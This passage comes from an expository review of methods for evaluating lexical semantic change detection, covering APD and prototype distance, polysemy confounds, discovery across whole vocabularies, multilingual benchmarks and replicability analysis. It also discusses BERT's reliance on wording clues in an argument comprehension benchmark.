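where d is the cosine distance and |Φ| is the number of vectors. Prototype distance instead averages the vectors within each period and compares the two averages:

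PRT = 1 − cos(μ₁, μ₂)

APD is the automatic counterpart of averaging human ratings across periods, which gave *Feder* a high change score because the word had many meanings all along. The table shows how this happens. If uses with the same sense have identical vectors and uses with different senses have vectors at right angles, as the table assumes, APD is the probability that a random earlier use and a random later use have different senses. The last column gives the same probability for two uses from the same period, averaged over the two periods.

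| Word | Earlier uses | Later uses | Graded change | Prototype distance | APD | APD within periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable sense | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two stable senses | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | .50 | .50 |
| Four stable senses | 25% each | 25% each | 0 | 0 | .75 | .75 |
| New sense | 100%, 0% | 70%, 30% | .41 | .08 | .30 | .21 |

Only the last word has changed, but APD ranks it below both stable words with several senses. Prototype distance ranks it first, and so does APD minus the last column, which is .09 for this word and 0 for the others.

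Prototype distance can miss a change in meaning because it compares only average vectors. If a word's earlier uses all had a meaning halfway between two later senses, the average could stay the same even though every use had changed.

In *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022) found the problem with APD in real text. They used the language model ELMo to score 690 English words for change between successive decades from the 1960s to the 2000s. Nine of the ten highest APD scores belonged to words such as "progressive" and "designate", whose meaning depends strongly on context but which had gained no new sense.

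Their main score combined APD with prototype distance. "Progressive" scored between .778 and .782 for every pair of decades. "Cell" scored only .695 when it gained the phone sense, slightly below the average for all words. The authors sorted the errors by eye and studied one model in one language, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They suggest comparing random halves of the same period to identify words like "progressive", as the last column of the table does.

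Seven of the ten highest scores for prototype distance came from words that appeared in unusual contexts in one decade. "Banish" scored highly in the 1990s because the texts included a novel with a character of that name.

### Does the best method depend on the test?

Kutuzov and Giulianelli (2020) reported in *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1* that neither APD nor prototype distance was better overall. With ELMo, APD scored much higher than prototype distance in English (.605 against .254) and Swedish (.569 against .252), but lower in German (.560 against .740) and Latin (−.113 against .360).

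Kutuzov and Giulianelli related APD's performance to the distribution of the gold scores. In English and Swedish, most words have low change scores, while the German and Latin scores are more evenly spread. Across these four lists and a fifth, older English one, APD always did worse when the median gold score was higher. With BERT the relation was weaker, with a correlation of −.5 calculated from their published scores. They had no plausible explanation for the pattern, and with only five lists it could be a coincidence.

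Periti and Tahmasebi (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, disagree. They tested four models in eight languages and concluded that APD was the most effective method however skewed the scores were. The evidence comes mainly from XL-LEXEME, a model trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With that model, APD did better in nine of eleven comparisons.

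Their results for the other models fit the earlier pattern. With multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a similar multilingual model, APD did better in English and Swedish, and prototype distance did better in German and Latin. Ordinary BERT, which they did not test on Latin, followed the same pattern in the other three languages. The pattern was therefore not peculiar to ELMo, but these results are not a new test of the explanation because the word lists were the same. A better model seems to have reduced the problem in German, where XL-LEXEME scored .839 with APD and .824 with prototype distance. In Latin, it still scored only .231 with APD and .506 with prototype distance.

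Polysemy might explain the Latin results. If APD gains some of its score by detecting words with many senses, it should do worst in Latin, where the number of senses is least related to the gold scores. Periti and Tahmasebi suspect that the Latin labels are of lower quality, but bad labels should also have lowered prototype distance's scores. But the polysemy explanation fails for German, where the correlation with the number of senses is as high as in English and prototype distance usually did better than APD.

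### Ranking change without finding the senses

Periti and Tahmasebi also checked whether models that correctly rank words recover the senses behind the ranking. They had the models judge pairs of uses in place of the human annotators, grouped the uses with the organisers' clustering algorithm, and calculated change from the groups.

| English words | XL-LEXEME | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of pairs | .626 | .606 |
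| Adjusted Rand index of the sense groups | .273 | .340 |
| Correlation with graded change | .801 | .818 |

Both models ranked the words well, even though the groups they used to do so matched the human groups poorly (an index of 1 would be a perfect match). XL-LEXEME had a similar gap in German (.799 for change and .300 for the groups) and Swedish (.721 and .249).

A low index can make the groups look worse than they are. Suppose a word has two equally common senses, and a model divides each into four equal groups without mixing the senses. The index is only .25. But if each group has the same proportion of earlier and later uses as the sense it came from, the graded change score is exactly right. Periti and Tahmasebi make the same general point about small but coherent groups, and consider the results moderately good given how often human annotators disagree.

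The models' groups were fairly pure. If each group is assigned to its most common human sense, 83% of uses are correct for XL-LEXEME and 88% for GPT-4. But purity is also high when one sense dominates or the groups are tiny, so high purity alone doesn't show that the groups match the human senses. A ranking score of .80 is good evidence that a model can order these words by how much they changed, but a lexicographer who wants to know which sense is new would need evidence about the groups themselves.

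### Argument comprehension and the word "not"

Researchers have tested SemEval-2018 Task 12 directly for a confound. Systems in this task received a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. They had to choose the warrant that made the argument work. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all redirect to Google.

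Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and all but one of the competition's systems scored 60% or less. A year later, BERT reached 77% in its best run, close to the 80% average of people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT had the knowledge of monopolies and search engines that such questions require, and looked for simpler clues in the wording.

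"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" measured how often a word appeared in only one of a question's two warrants (its coverage) and how often that warrant was correct (its productivity). The strongest clue it reports was "not". Over the whole dataset, "not" appeared in only one warrant in 64% of the questions, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time, but in the test questions it was correct only 52% of the time. A system that relied on "not" alone and guessed the rest would have got less than 52% of the test right, so BERT, which scored higher, must have used other clues as well.

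Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone. Without a claim or a reason there is no argument to complete, but BERT still got 71% right in its best run. Adding the reason raised this by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, and Niven and Kao sum the three figures to account for the full 77%. That sum is questionable, because gains from separate experiments need not add up and the best of 20 runs depends partly on luck. The medians, 67.5% for the warrants alone and 71.2% for the whole argument, are more reliable.

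Niven and Kao's corrected test is stronger evidence. The wrong warrants in this task support the opposite claim, so they added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the other warrant as the right answer. Any clue in the warrants now points to the right answer in one version of the question and the wrong answer in the other. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its median to 50.5%.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This fairly describes what BERT learned from the original training data, where it could do well using the warrants alone. It doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn more from better data. BERT did score above chance after training on questions with negated claims, but Niven and Kao attribute this to other patterns in the wording.

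Earlier papers had shown signs of trouble. Niven and Kao's entry in the competition, *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), included a version that ignored the claim. The original paper on the task, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), reports that neural models did no better than guessing after the researchers added reversed questions to the training data, and treats this as evidence that looking at words and phrases was not enough to solve the task. But the reversed questions had also removed the clues in the warrants, and BERT's later results showed that such clues were enough for a high score on the original test.

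Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, ran the corrected test on models that had not been trained on the task and so could not have learned its clues. They turned each option into a full argument and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. BERT scored 51.7% and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on much more text, scored 59.9%, compared with 90.9% for people. These 2019 scores are little evidence of what models can do in 2026.

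Newer results are harder to interpret. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice between warrants among its 46 argumentation tasks, but it uses the original dataset. GPT-4.1 averaged an F1 score of about .56 across the five reasoning tasks, which doesn't show how well the model chose warrants, let alone whether it used the argument to do so.

### Testing whether a system uses a confound

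A confound can be present in the data without a system relying on it. Schlechtweg and colleagues checked whether systems relied on polysemy. In almost all cases, the systems' predictions correlated less with the number of senses than the gold scores did, and some correlations were negative. They concluded that the systems were only moderately biased towards polysemy. Many of the 2020 systems therefore didn't use the sense count as a shortcut, but this result doesn't rule it out for later systems that use APD.

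For any one system, researchers can calculate how well its ranking matches the gold ranking among words with similar numbers of senses. The partial correlation estimates this as

r(partial) = (r(sg) − r(sp) × r(gp)) / √((1 − r(sp)²)(1 − r(gp)²))

Here s is the system's ranking, g the gold ranking and p the ranking by number of senses. In English, r(gp) is .72. If a system scores .80 and its ranking correlates at .70 with the number of senses, the partial correlation is .60. If it scores .42 and its ranking correlates at .50 with the number of senses, the partial correlation is only .10. These estimates are very uncertain because there are only 37 words. They may also overcorrect, because the number of senses and the amount of change are both derived from the same groups.

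Researchers can learn more by changing the data, as Niven and Kao did. For semantic change, they could shuffle each word's uses between the two periods, as Dubossarsky and colleagues did with whole collections of text. Shuffling keeps the same uses and senses but removes any change between the periods. A system that detects change should score the real version clearly higher than the shuffled one, while a system that responds to polysemy will score both about the same.

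In the earlier example, the word that gained a sense has an APD of .30. After shuffling, 85% of its uses in each period have the old sense and 15% the new one, and its APD is still about .26. Most of its score would therefore come from having two senses. This test needs no new annotation, but it only detects confounds that remain after shuffling. If a word seems to have changed because the later texts are all newspapers, shuffling removes the difference in genre along with any change in meaning, and the system will appear to pass.

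## Does success on chosen words carry over to a whole vocabulary?

A system could pass every check for confounds on the 156 words and still be little help to a lexicographer, who has no list of words to judge and must find the changed ones among thousands of others. Researchers call this task discovery. In SemEval-2020 Task 1, by contrast, the organisers supplied the candidates and took about half of them from records of known changes.

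*Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* defines discovery as deciding, for every word that occurs in the texts of both periods, whether it gained or lost a sense. Formally, this is Subtask 1 of SemEval-2020 Task 1 with a much longer word list. But nobody has balanced the longer list or removed its proper names, foreign words and wrongly analysed forms. Phan-Tat and colleagues count the lack of a discovery test among the weaknesses of SemEval-2020 Task 1.

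### Why false alarms multiply

Suppose a detector has a recall, or sensitivity, of 70% and a specificity of 70%, which means that it correctly leaves 70% of the stable words alone. If a share π of all words have changed, its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is

precision = .7π / (.7π + .3(1 − π))

The table applies this to 1,000 words.

| Words that have changed | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
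|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 30% | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| 10% | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 2% | 14 | 294 | 5% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but its precision falls because it has more stable words to misjudge and fewer changed words to find.

If 2% of words have changed, a detector with the same sensitivity needs a specificity of 98.6% for half of its alarms to be right. The English list in SemEval-2020 Task 1 has only 21 stable words, too few to show whether a system reaches that specificity. A detector with a specificity of 95% would have about a one-in-three chance of making no false alarms on those 21 words, yet only 22% of its alarms would be right in a vocabulary where 2% of words had changed.

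### How many words change?

The 2% figure is only an assumption, and two studies that annotated randomly chosen words found far more change. *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* drew 500 words from the German SemEval texts, leaving out the 48 target words. Native speakers then judged uses of 30 of the 500, picked at random. About 30% of the judged words had gained or lost a sense (the paper's text gives ten words, but its table implies nine).

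The other study, *LSCDiscovery* (Zamora-Reina, Bravo-Marquez and Schlechtweg, 2022), describes a shared task on Spanish. The organisers compared texts from 1810–1906 with texts from 1994–2020 and annotated 100 words, 15 they had picked as likely changes and 85 they had drawn at random. Their published figures imply that 45 of the 100 counted as changed. At most 15 of those were picked words, so at least 30 of the 85 random words (35%) counted as changed.

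Some of these changes are probably sampling noise. The German study sampled 25 uses of each word per period and the Spanish one 20, and both counted a sense as gained or lost if it appeared at most once in one period and at least three times in the other. A sense that makes up 10% of a word's uses in both periods would meet that condition by chance about a quarter of the time. Both studies also compared texts many decades apart. Far fewer words are likely to have changed between texts only a few years apart, so 2% may be closer to the truth there.

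### Ranking thousands of words

The Spanish task, LSCDiscovery, was the first shared task to ask for predictions about a whole vocabulary. Participants ranked 4,385 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs by how much their meanings had changed. The organisers could not annotate them all, so they scored each ranking on 60 hidden words. The best system's correlation with the gold scores was .735, about the same as the best German score in SemEval-2020 Task 1 (.725). Zamora-Reina and colleagues conclude that systems for graded change are ready for real problems in lexicography and historical semantics.

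The hidden words were a better sample than the SemEval lists because most of them were drawn at random from the vocabulary. The organisers therefore assume the results hold roughly for all 4,385 words. But they dropped 20 of the 100 annotated words because annotators agreed too little about them, so the remaining words were probably easier than the vocabulary as a whole. With 60 words, the 95% interval around .735 runs from about .57 to .84.

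Having to rank thousands of other words made little difference to the score. The best correlation was again .735 in a second phase, after the organisers had revealed the 60 words. A method that scores each word separately will do equally well on those 60 words however many others it has to score.

A correlation over 60 words is also weak evidence about the top of the ranking, which is the part a lexicographer would read. The top 1% of the Spanish list is 44 words, and a random sample of 60 would include fewer than one of them on average. A system could therefore rank names and tagging errors highest and still score .735.

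Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, looked at where words known to have changed meaning appear in a ranking of a large vocabulary. Tsakalidis (2019), in *Mining the UK Web Archive for Semantic Change Detection*, had already proposed a rank-based evaluation, with a dataset of more than 47,000 words from 2000 to 2013. But the 2025 paper tested many of the methods that had since done well on curated lists.

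Umarova and her co-authors used the English SemEval data, with texts from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to compare, and posts from an online forum for Liverpool Football Club supporters, with 2011–2013 to compare against 2017. Earlier researchers had already labelled 97 words from the forum for change. In each collection, they took the 15 labelled words with the highest change scores and ranked them against the rest of the vocabulary, excluding its rarest and most frequent words. If no other word had changed as much, a perfect method would put the 15 words in the first 15 places, for a mean rank of 8.

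They tried four language models with five ways of measuring change. The best mean rank was 351 on the forum data and 3,405 on the SemEval data. Periti and Tahmasebi's recommendation of APD on curated lists was based on combining it with XL-LEXEME, and that combination had a mean rank of 5,302 on the SemEval data.

Corrections for known biases helped in some cases. One correction compares each word's change score only with those of words of similar frequency. With it, the best mean rank on the forum data was 80. Another shuffles a word's uses between the periods and discards the word if its real score is not clearly higher than the shuffled ones. With this test, the best mean rank on the SemEval data was 497. But when Umarova and colleagues applied the test to BERT's prototype distances on the forum data, it rejected four of the 15 known changes, and the mean rank worsened from 547 to 3,396.

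Mean ranks make the methods look worse than they are, because a few very low-ranked words dominate the average. A method that ranked ten of the words in the first ten places and the other five at 10,000 would have a mean rank of 3,337. One of the corrected methods ranked its first few known changes in the forum data almost perfectly. But even with this correction, roughly a third of the 15 words ranked around 100th or lower, and some methods ranked a few below 10,000th.

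Another problem with the SemEval figures is that the gold scores apply to dictionary forms, but the study ranked words as they appear in the texts. The 37 target words became 82 forms, and the 15 "words" came from these. Some of the forms are rare and may not show a change that is obvious in the word as a whole. Umarova and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed to the poor ranks.

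### Are the top-ranked words real changes?

A word known to have changed may also rank low because many unlabelled words changed more. Umarova and colleagues therefore had annotators check the 15 words each method ranked highest, excluding proper names. At least three annotators judged each word. Each annotator read a new sample of up to five sentences from each period and decided whether the word's main sense differed.

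They did this for three methods, all using BERT. The first, prototype distance, compares a word's average vectors, as before. The second groups a word's uses and compares the groups' sizes in each period. The third uses the model to generate words that could replace the target in each sentence, and compares the replacements.

| Method | SemEval English: mean rank of known changes | SemEval English: top 15 confirmed | Forum: mean rank of known changes | Forum: top 15 confirmed |
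|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype distance | 4,412 | 14 (93%) | 547 | 3 (20%) |
| Groups of uses | 5,500 | 14 (93%) | 2,046 | 8 (53%) |
| Replacement words | 7,798 | 12 (80%) | 916 | 6 (40%) |

The two measures gave opposite results. On the SemEval data, the methods ranked the known changes very low, but nearly all of their top words had really changed. On the forum data, the known changes ranked higher, but at least half of the top words were false alarms for two of the three methods, and nearly half were for the third. Correcting the replacement method for frequency improved the mean rank of the known changes in the forum data from 916 to 100, but the number of confirmed words in its top 15 fell from six to three.

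Umarova and colleagues compare the first measure to recall and the second to precision, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. But the first measures recall only for changes that somebody had already labelled. If 30% of a 10,000-word vocabulary has changed, even an excellent method could rank many of the 3,000 changed words above the 15 known ones. The high share of confirmed words on the SemEval data suggests that this happened to some extent. Nobody checked the words below the top 15, so that share cannot show that it happened thousands of times.

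The time span probably explains much of the difference between the two collections. Over a century, many words change meaning, so a word with a high score is likely to have really changed. Over about five years, few words do, and more of the high scores come from new topics. For example, the contexts of "Torres" changed when the football player Fernando Torres left Liverpool for Chelsea, although the name still referred to the same person. The annotators never saw player names like this, but anyone using the raw rankings would have to sort through them.

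Kutuzov and colleagues found a similar result when they compared successive decades. Their combined score correlated at .546 with the gold scores on the English SemEval list, but none of its ten highest values for the 690 words was a clear case of a word gaining or losing a sense. "Virtual", which gained its computer sense in the 1990s, scored .769, below all ten. A method with a single vector per word did no better, and most of its top ten were names such as "Jessica" and "Clayton".

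The two collections differ in genre as well as time span. The forum posts are informal and full of in-jokes, while the SemEval texts come from a historical collection balanced by genre. With only two collections, the study cannot separate the effect of time span from that of genre.

The samples of words are also small. The gap between 14 and 3 confirmed words for prototype distance is too large to be luck, but the gap between 8 and 3 on the forum data could be (p ≈ .13), so the study doesn't show which method is best there. Annotators may also have counted some stable words as changed. If a word has two equally common senses in both periods, and five random sentences are drawn from each period, the main sense will differ between the two samples half the time. Giving several annotators different sentences reduces this risk, but the study had no random words to show how often it happens.

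The German study did include random words for comparison. The researchers tuned two methods on the German SemEval words and applied them to the sample of 500. SGNS gives each word a single vector per period, and the other method measures prototype distance with BERT. After the researchers filtered out names, foreign words and other errors, 27 of the words flagged by SGNS and 75 of those flagged by BERT remained. Annotators confirmed 18 of the 27 SGNS words (67%) and 17 of 30 words drawn at random from the 75 BERT words (57%), compared with about 30% of words chosen at random.

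Both methods therefore seem to help, although only SGNS beat the random words by clearly more than chance. The ten-point difference between the two methods is weak evidence, on samples this small, for the paper's claim that SGNS is clearly better. These results are also not directly comparable with the 80% to 93% on the SemEval English data. The German methods flagged 5% and 15% of the words they were given, while Umarova and colleagues checked only the top 15 words in a vocabulary of more than 10,000, where precision should be higher.

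*Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* reports almost the same score for SGNS on the new words (.714) as on the SemEval list (.738). The score combines precision and recall. Recall was 53% on the SemEval list but automatically 100% on the new words, because the annotators checked only words that SGNS had flagged. This makes the method seem to transfer better than it did. If about 30% of the 500 words had changed, SGNS found 18 of roughly 150.

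Many of the false alarms were words whose contexts had changed but whose meaning had not. *Angriffswaffe* (offensive weapon) referred to swords and spears in the earlier texts and to nuclear weapons in the later ones. Others, such as *neunjährig* (nine-year-old, or lasting nine years), occur in many different contexts. A discovery system has to handle such words, which organisers can easily leave out of a prepared list.

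Even when a system correctly flags a word as changed, a lexicographer may learn nothing new. The researchers compared 21 of the words with dictionaries, and for 17 of them at least one of three dictionaries already listed every sense. The other four included *Zehner*, which had come to mean a winning sequence of numbers in the national lottery. *Detection of Non-recorded Word Senses in English and Swedish* (Lautenschlager and Hengchen, 2024) searches for such gaps directly by comparing uses of a word with its dictionary entry. Its system found considerably more uses with unrecorded senses than a random sample did. This result is more relevant to lexicographers than a correlation on 37 words.

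### What happens with less text?

Discovery also becomes harder when there is less text. Ehrenworth and Keith (2023), in *Literary Intertextual Semantic Change Detection*, wanted to find words that two books use differently. A novel has about 150,000 words, while the English SemEval texts have more than six million per period, so they cut the English, German and Swedish texts to about that of a novel per period. They kept every sentence that annotators had judged and filled any remaining space at random. They repeated this 500 times and tested three systems on the original target words.

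They report that the correlations fell by an average of 67%. The correlation for UG_Student_Intern, which won Subtask 2, fell from .527 to .049, and the correlation for UWB, which won Subtask 1, fell from .481 to .269. The two systems are very similar, except that UG_Student_Intern measures the straight-line distance between a word's two vectors, while UWB measures the angle between them. UG_Student_Intern was better on the full texts but much worse on the short ones, so the leaderboard would have been a poor guide for someone choosing between the systems to study novels.

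The 67% figure is approximate because the full-text averages for these two systems include Latin and the short-text averages do not. Without Latin, UWB's loss is 52% rather than 44%. The third system, based on BERT, had a published English score of .627, which Ehrenworth and Keith could not reproduce. In their own tests it scored .336 with nearly all the English text and .320 with 150,000 words, so having less text hardly affected it. They suggest that its earlier training on other texts made up for the shortage, whereas the other two systems learn only from the texts they compare.

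The results also varied widely from sample to sample. UWB's average correlation on the English words was .106, with a standard deviation of .108, even though the annotated sentences were the same every time. Someone with a single pair of books has only one sample and no gold scores to check the result against.

Ehrenworth and Keith then applied the BERT-based system to Frantz Fanon's *The Wretched of the Earth* and Saidiya Hartman's *Scenes of Subjection*. It ranked "however" as the most changed word, though both authors use it in the same way. Ehrenworth and Keith considered four of the top ten words worth a literary analysis. These included "violence", which they had expected when they chose the books, and "political", which surprised them. Fanon mostly applies "political" to parties and the state, while Hartman asks whether the idea of the political can describe enslaved people's resistance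 at all.

This example covers one pair of books, and the researchers judged the results themselves. But it shows why a system with a low score can still be useful. A critic can easily ignore an unhelpful suggestion like "however", and a single good one may lead to an article. Checking the suggestions still took the researchers a lot of work, and it would be impractical for a project with thousands of them.

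### The case for a prepared list

Prepared lists have the advantage of testing only the method for measuring change. When a discovery system puts a name or a wrongly tagged verb at the top of its ranking, the fault may lie with the filter or the tagger rather than with that method. With a clean list, researchers can compare two methods without also comparing the rest of each system.

Labelling the 4,385 Spanish words would also have cost more than €560,000 at SemEval's rate of €128 per word. If few words change, most of that money would go to labelling unchanged words. If 2% of words had changed, a random list of 156 would contain about three changed words, which is too few to measure sensitivity. The case for choosing words is weaker when the texts are a century or more apart. If 30% of words had changed, a random list of the same length would contain about 47 changed words, compared with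 67 in the SemEval lists.

Sensitivity is also more likely than specificity to carry over from a prepared list to a whole vocabulary. The changed words on the list are real examples of what a lexicographer is looking for, even if they are better documented than most. The stable words are ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives, with no names of football players or characters from novels. A system's false-alarm rate on them therefore does little to predict how often it will wrongly flag such names in a full vocabulary.

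## Can results in four languages support claims about language in general?

Researchers usually report results on SemEval-2020 Task 1 as an average over English, German, Latin and Swedish. This average does not measure how well a method works on language in general, because even a test of the whole German vocabulary would give no direct evidence about Turkish or Chinese.

The winner of Subtask 2, UG_Student_Intern, scored .422 in English, .725 in German, .412 in Latin and .547 in Swedish, an average of .527. The margin of about .13 calculated earlier for this average treats the words as the sample, so it applies to other words in the same four languages. A claim about other languages has to treat the languages as the sample, just as Clark argued for words. There are then only four observations, with a standard deviation of .146, and the 95% interval is

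.527 ± 3.18 × .146/√4, or about .29 to .76

The multiplier of 3.18 again comes from the t distribution. This interval is for the average over many languages. A historian of Portuguese wants to know how the system will do in one new language, and the formula for that is

.527 ± 3.18 × .146 × √(1 + ¼), or about .01 to 1.05

Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, this range rules out almost nothing except a negative score.

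Both intervals are only illustrations, because they treat the four languages as a random sample of the world's 7,000 or so, which they are not. All four are Indo-European, and English, German and Swedish are all Germanic. Languages this closely related may well give more similar scores than a random four would, in which case the true uncertainty is larger.

Some of the variation between the four scores also comes from the choice of words. A standard test for equality of the four correlations gives a p-value of about .16, so the winner's scores alone don't show that its method works better in German. The ten highest-ranked teams in Schlechtweg and colleagues' table all did best in German, but they were tested on the same 48 words, which may have been easier to rank.

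The winner's lead is even less secure. The winner scored .097 higher than the runner-up, Jiaxin & Jinan, in English and .008 higher in German, but .028 lower in Latin and .041 lower in Swedish. Without English, the runner-up would have won. Each language had a different best team among those in the table: NLPCR in English (.436), UG_Student_Intern in German, RPI-Trust in Latin (.462) and UWB in Swedish (.604). NLPCR scored only .114 in Swedish.

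### What varies along with the language

The four tests differ in much more than language. The scanning errors in the table below are those that Phan-Tat and colleagues found in 200 lines per language.

| Language | Earlier and later texts (millions of words) | Years covered | Scanning errors | What annotators compared | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 70.2 and 72.3 | 190 | 70 | pairs of uses | .725 |
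| Swedish | 71.0 and 110.0 | 113 | 302 | pairs of uses | .547 |
| English | 6.5 and 6.7 | 200 | 7 | pairs of uses | .422 |
| Latin | 1.7 and 9.4 | 2,200 | 1 | uses with dictionary definitions | .412 |

Of the four languages, Latin has the least text, the longest time span and the fewest scanning errors, and it was annotated by a different method. Any of these except the scanning errors could explain a low score on Latin, and so could the language itself. Four scores cannot separate these explanations, because a model with one effect for each would have more unknowns than observations.

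Scanning errors can't explain why scores differed between the languages, since the two languages with the most errors had the highest scores. The amount of text is a more plausible explanation, and Ehrenworth and Keith showed its effect directly by shrinking the texts while keeping the languages and target words the same. Experiments like theirs can separate causes that a comparison of languages cannot. For example, cutting the German texts to the size of the Latin ones would show how much of the gap remains.

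Systems that represent each use separately may also score lower in Latin because the language models they start from were usually trained on far more modern English than Latin. This can't explain the winner's low Latin score, because its vectors came from the task's own texts. Schlechtweg and colleagues add that most methods were developed for living languages, and that some German systems used settings from earlier German studies. Some teams also concentrated on certain languages and submitted dummy answers for the others, so a low score may only show that a team didn't try in that language.

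### Datasets since 2020

Later datasets have added languages, though most are no larger than the original ones.

| Dataset | Year | Language | Targets | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIACR-Ita | 2020 | Italian | 18 words | binary change |
| RuShiftEval | 2021 | Russian | 111 nouns, 99 of them in the test | ranking by average human rating |
| LSCDiscovery | 2022 | Spanish | 80 words, 60 of them in the test | graded and binary change |
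| NorDiaChange | 2022 | Norwegian | two sets of 40 nouns | graded and binary change |
| ChiWUG | 2023 | Chinese | 40 words | graded and binary change |
| AXOLOTL'24 | 2024 | Finnish, Russian, German | individual uses of words | finding and defining new senses |
| DWUGs-IT | 2024 | Italian | 26 words | graded and binary change |

*The LSCD Benchmark* (Schlechtweg, Virk and Arefyev, 2024) combines several of these datasets with a common scoring procedure. According to Fedorova, Mickus and colleagues (2024), in *AXOLOTL’24 Shared Task on Multilingual Explainable Semantic Change Modeling*, earlier shared tasks concentrated on detecting change, whereas in theirs systems must explain it.

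Only Chinese and Finnish in this table are outside the Indo-European family. Italian and Spanish descend from Latin, and Norwegian is closely related to Swedish. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), which introduces a dataset of slang and standard usage, still describes the older test, SemEval-2020 Task 1, as the most widely used benchmark in the field.

One obstacle is a shortage of dated texts. In *Dynamics of Meaning*, Jayatilleke and de Silva (2026) studied Sinhala, the first language of about 17 million people in Sri Lanka, using the largest historical collection available, which has 185 documents. A printed book may be centuries younger than its text, so they kept only the 59 books with a known date of writing. These contain 64,813 words, a hundredth as many as in the earlier English texts in SemEval-2020 Task 1. The study compares six centuries, averaging fewer than 11,000 words each. A word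 would have to make up about 1% of a century's text to provide 100 uses, as many as the SemEval organisers found, and few words are that common.

For many other languages, recent texts are easier to find. *DHPLT* (2026) provides texts in 41 languages from 12 families, with a million documents for each of three periods. It also includes suggested target words and ready-made representations of their uses. To turn this dataset into a test, researchers would still need people to judge whether the words had changed.

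### Why did different methods win in different languages?

In SemEval-2020 Task 1, static vectors (one per word and period) did better than contextual ones (one per use), and they also did better in DIACR-Ita. Basile, Caputo and colleagues (2020), in *DIACR-Ita @ EVALITA2020*, gave nine teams 18 Italian words, six of which had gained a sense between the periods 1948–1970 and 1990–2014. Two teams with static vectors tied for first with an accuracy of .944, and the best contextual system scored .722.

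That difference is four words. Both winners missed only the word *tac*. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of .125 if the contextual system also missed it, and .22 if it did not. The Italian result is therefore weak evidence that static vectors are better, even for Italian. Laicher, Baldissin and colleagues, who built the contextual system, report in *CL-IMS @ DIACR-Ita* that they had tuned it on the English SemEval data, where it did well, and that this success did not carry over to Italian.

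*RuShiftEval* (Pivovarova and Kutuzov, 2021) reversed the order, with contextual systems ahead of static ones. It asked teams to rank 99 Russian nouns by how much their meanings had changed between each pair of the pre-Soviet, Soviet and post-Soviet periods. The three best systems were all contextual, with average correlations of .802, .791 and .720. The best static system, from UWB, scored .417, a gap far too large to be luck.

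Zamora-Reina and colleagues call the results of the three competitions "(seemingly) contradictory". The results would contradict each other only if the competitions had differed in language alone, and Pivovarova and Kutuzov point to three other differences. Teams could train on about 140 Russian words that earlier researchers had labelled in the same way. The leading teams used new methods that predicted how a human annotator would rate a pair of uses. The gold score for each word was the average of such ratings for pairs with one use from each of two periods, so a system that predicted these ratings well was computing almost the same score.

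The leaderboard gives some idea of which differences mattered. One entry trained static vectors on the labelled Russian words and scored .392, slightly below UWB. Another combined average pairwise distance with prototype distance, the contextual methods of 2020, and scored .453. So neither labelled words nor contextual vectors alone were enough to match the leaders' scores. The three leaders differed in having trained contextual models to predict the ratings. Two of them had first trained on English word-sense data, so some of what the models learned from it seems to have been useful in Russian.

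The gold scores also mean something different. *Raschet* ("calculation" or "settlement") has an average rating of about 2 out of 4 for every pair of periods, which counts as strong change. But a stable word with several senses, like *Feder*, would get a similar rating. Pivovarova and Kutuzov acknowledge that their measure can overlook rare senses that appear or disappear, and they expect systems that group uses into senses to rank higher under another measure.

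The Russian results therefore refute the general claim that contextual vectors are worse at this task, but they don't show that Russian suits them better than German or Italian does. To test that, researchers would have to run the same systems on all these languages with the same kind of labels and the same amount of training data.

### In how many languages does a gain hold?

Researchers who test a method in several languages often count the languages in which it is significantly better than a rival. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) shows that this count is unreliable. If two systems are equally good in all four languages, the chance of at least one significant result at the .05 level is 1 − .95⁴, or 19%. With 100 datasets, it is over 99%.

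Replicability analysis asks instead for the largest number u such that the data support the claim "system A is better in at least u of these N languages". It starts with an ordinary p-value for each language and sorts them from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍N₎. For each u, it then calculates a combined p-value in one of two ways:

Bonferroni: (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

Fisher: P(χ² ≥ −2 Σ ln p₍ᵢ₎), summed from i = u to N, where χ² has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom

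Both formulas leave out the u − 1 strongest results and compute a p-value to test for a difference in the rest. The estimated number of languages with a difference is the largest u for which this p-value and those for all smaller u are at most .05. This estimate exceeds the true number at most 5% of the time.

Suppose A's advantage over B has p-values of .004, .015, .03 and .20 in four languages.

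| Claim | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Better in at least 1 language | .016 | .0002 |
| Better in at least 2 | .045 | .005 |
| Better in at least 3 | .060 | .037 |
| Better in all 4 | .200 | .200 |

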